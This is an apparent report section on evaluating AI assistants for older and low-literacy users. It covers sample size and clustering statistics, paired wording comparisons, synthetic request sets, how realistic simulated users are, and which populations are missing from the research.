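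Most tests fall between the extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between results from the same person, from 0 (none) to 1 (always the same). If ten people do ten tasks each, the 100 tasks give about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, that is 36 tasks, and the interval widens to about 64% to 90%. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Recruiting 50 people for two tasks each is therefore better than recruiting ten people for ten each.

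Detecting rare mistakes takes far larger tests. If the assistant sends nothing to the wrong person in 100 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For someone who sends one message a day, that is roughly one misdirected message a month.

A language model's scores also vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If the test doesn't need people to answer questions, the developer can run each request several times and average the results. In an example by Miller, a second run cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from which tasks happened to be in the test.

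### The same request in two wordings

To find out whether an assistant fails because of how people phrase things, a developer can test it on the same tasks in both people's own words and tidy wording. If each wording were tested on different tasks, one set might happen to be easier. Using the same tasks removes that source of error, so the developer needs fewer tasks to detect a difference.

When Zhan and colleagues rewrote their 100 instructions, AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, a gain of 24 percentage points with a 95% interval of 14 to 34. With a different 100 tasks for each wording, the standard error would have been √(0.37 × 0.63 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.069, and the interval about 11 to 37 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would have taken about 180 tasks for each wording, or 360 in total instead of 100.

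The paired design works because it focuses on the tasks whose result changed. The published interval implies that roughly 28 tasks went from failure to success and four from success to failure. If wording made no difference, the split should have been close to 16 and 16. The other 68 tasks had the same result both times, mostly because they were easy or hard in any wording.

Comparing two versions with the same participants is harder when the assistant asks questions. Someone who has just explained which Maria they meant will answer faster the second time, so half the participants should start with one version and half with the other. The developer still has to account for several requests coming from the same person.

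### Made-up requests

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers also generate requests with language models. Sharifi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 514 descriptions of technology problems in the style of their diary messages, each with a clearer rewording. They call the set Synthetic Technology Assistance Queries (STAQ). They showed the model three example messages for each type of flaw, such as verbosity or missing context, and had it copy the phrasing and tone. To avoid stereotypes, they didn't tell it to imitate an older adult.

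The invented messages repeat words about as much as the real ones, and software that compares meanings found a large overlap between the two sets. Two experts in ageing and technology rated a random sample of 50 invented messages, judging 40 likely to have come from an older adult, one possible and nine unlikely. With a sample of that size, the share they would rate likely in the whole set could be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

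But messages that experts find plausible may still be unrealistic, because experts and language models can share a stereotype. In one published example, the writer can't turn off a "tablet thingie", which sounds close to caricature. The experts also judged only invented messages, so it's unclear how many genuine ones they would have called unlikely.

A bigger problem is that these messages have no real user's intent behind them. One is a complaint that Facebook isn't working like before, with a question about how to make it normal. GPT-4o rewords it as a question about how to go back to the app's earlier version or settings. A real user might have meant that the text had shrunk, and a researcher could have asked them. STAQ has no such users to ask, so the third step of the procedure is impossible.

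STAQ's mix of problems also differs from the diary's. Messages that lack critical context make up 23% of STAQ, compared with 42% of the diary, so an assistant's success rate on STAQ doesn't estimate its success with the people who wrote the diary. The set is still useful for quickly checking whether a new version of an assistant handles this style of message worse. Sharifi and colleagues write that synthetic data should never replace evaluation with people.

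### Simulated users

A simulated user tests more than a made-up request does, because a language model also answers the assistant's questions. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave more details at once than people did, and when GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

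More realistic simulators are hard to build. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to revise one model's instructions, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

An unrealistic simulator can still be useful for ranking systems. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. The simulator also judged which search results were relevant, and ranking competing systems by those judgements gave much the same order as using assessments from NIST, the US standards agency.

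Few studies check simulators against older or less educated people, and their results are mostly discouraging. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the agent averaged a 50% success rate with a simulated user. That is close to its 52.1% with older white participants but far above its 33.4% with older Black participants. Even the close match is partly luck, because when tasks are grouped by difficulty, the simulated and real success rates differ by an average of 14.5 percentage points for older white participants and 20.5 for older Black participants. These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers judged each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs, so some tasks would have looked very easy or very hard by chance. But that affects both groups, so it doesn't explain why the simulator fits older Black participants worse.

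Testing with simulated users can also lead developers to focus on the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated ones, and attributed 62% of the failures to the user in the first group but only 40% in the second. If people often misread things or leave them out, an assistant for inexperienced users has to handle those mistakes, and tests with simulated users will understate that need.

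*From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) had more encouraging results overall. It compared simulated older adults with 20 real ones on whether they would adopt care technology in eight situations, and the average answers had a correlation of 0.974. The match was worse within social groups. Changing the level of trust changed the decisions of 33% of the poorer real participants but only 17% of the simulated ones. Among better-off people, it changed the decisions of 67% of real participants and 83% of simulated ones. These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests the groups were very small, so one person could account for each difference.

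Low literacy may be especially hard to simulate. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), a language model imitated patients with more education better than those with less. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) offers a likely reason. People who have trouble reading charts rarely write about the difficulty, so a model has few examples to learn from, and the mistakes it makes on purpose may be too coherent. This should be even more true of people who have trouble reading text. Panda recommends simulated readers for exploring early designs, but not for final evaluation or accessibility testing.

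Developers can instead script a simulated user who has these difficulties. The simulated patient with low health literacy in *DischargeBench* (2026) misreads dosing intervals and hides confusion by agreeing. This is a good way to test whether an assistant accepts a false "yes", but it tests the assistant against the researchers' idea of such a patient. The people who judge a simulator's realism may also lack the experience it imitates. Fourteen people judged the simulator in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026). Many had relevant expertise, but twelve had doctorates and none was 65 or over.

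Giving the model more information about a person doesn't make its simulation of them much more accurate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated "twins" of individual Americans from their answers to over 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between their answers was only 0.20. The twins were about as accurate as simulations built from 14 demographic facts (74.8% and 74.6%, a difference that could easily be chance). A simulation of a 78-year-old is therefore largely a guess based on her age, schooling and similar facts.

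Simulated consent deserves particular caution. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), models given no personal details about a user defaulted to an average user's privacy choices and did poorly at simulating more restrictive people. A simulated user letting the assistant read its messages is therefore weak evidence that a wary older person would.

Simulation works best as a first stage. Pranav M R and colleagues trained their image assistant on simulated users, and the improvement carried over to 76 real people. For testing, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many versions, then checking the ranking by having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. When the assistant is meant for older and low-literacy users, the testers have to include people with low literacy, because a simulator is least likely to predict their results.

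### What each kind of study misses

Laboratory tasks allow a fair comparison because everyone tries to do the same thing, but the researcher chooses the goal. The participants in both customer-service studies had written instructions in front of them, so they couldn't forget what they wanted, and someone who reads poorly could hardly have taken part.

Diaries capture real problems, but only those that people bother to report. Halfway through their study, Sharifi and colleagues were getting about one message a week from each participant, despite sending reminders every two days. Participants could send voice messages but reported all their problems in text, so a diary like this won't reach people who avoid writing.

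Home recordings, such as those from Johns Hopkins, capture failures that people forget or never notice. They don't always show what the person meant, and they omit requests that people never made because they assumed the device couldn't help.

Benchmarks cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but usually no user takes part who could answer a question or be misled by a wrong result. The scoring can also be weak. Qwen3-VL-Flash, one of the nine systems under test, scored the live part of ElderBench. Its verdicts on AutoGLM matched human judgement 93% of the time, which leaves about nine of 130 tasks where they differed.

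### Who is missing

People new to devices are absent from most of this research. The diary study required participants to use a phone or tablet at least once a week, and Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that none of their older participants were digital novices. The people who rated the system's follow-up questions were well educated, and ten of the 27 who gave their education had a master's degree or a doctorate. To reach beginners, researchers could recruit at shops and libraries where people come for help with a first phone, and lend a device to anyone who doesn't own one.

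A few studies include people with dementia, but these participants mostly read commands aloud or had a carer's help. Researchers may avoid including them because consent is difficult. A person may agree to take part and forget a few days later, so the researcher should explain the study again at each visit and stop if the person seems unwilling, even if a relative has signed a consent form. Short sessions at home, with the person's own phone, would also show how they use an assistant better than an hour in a laboratory would.

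Studies of adults with low literacy in rich countries are the hardest to find, although this group made up about a quarter of adults in the OECD survey. Online recruitment, written consent forms and typed tasks each exclude some of them. Researchers could recruit through adult literacy classes and community centres, explain the study aloud and accept spoken consent. However, people in literacy classes have already told somebody about their difficulty, so a study that recruits only there will miss those who still hide it.
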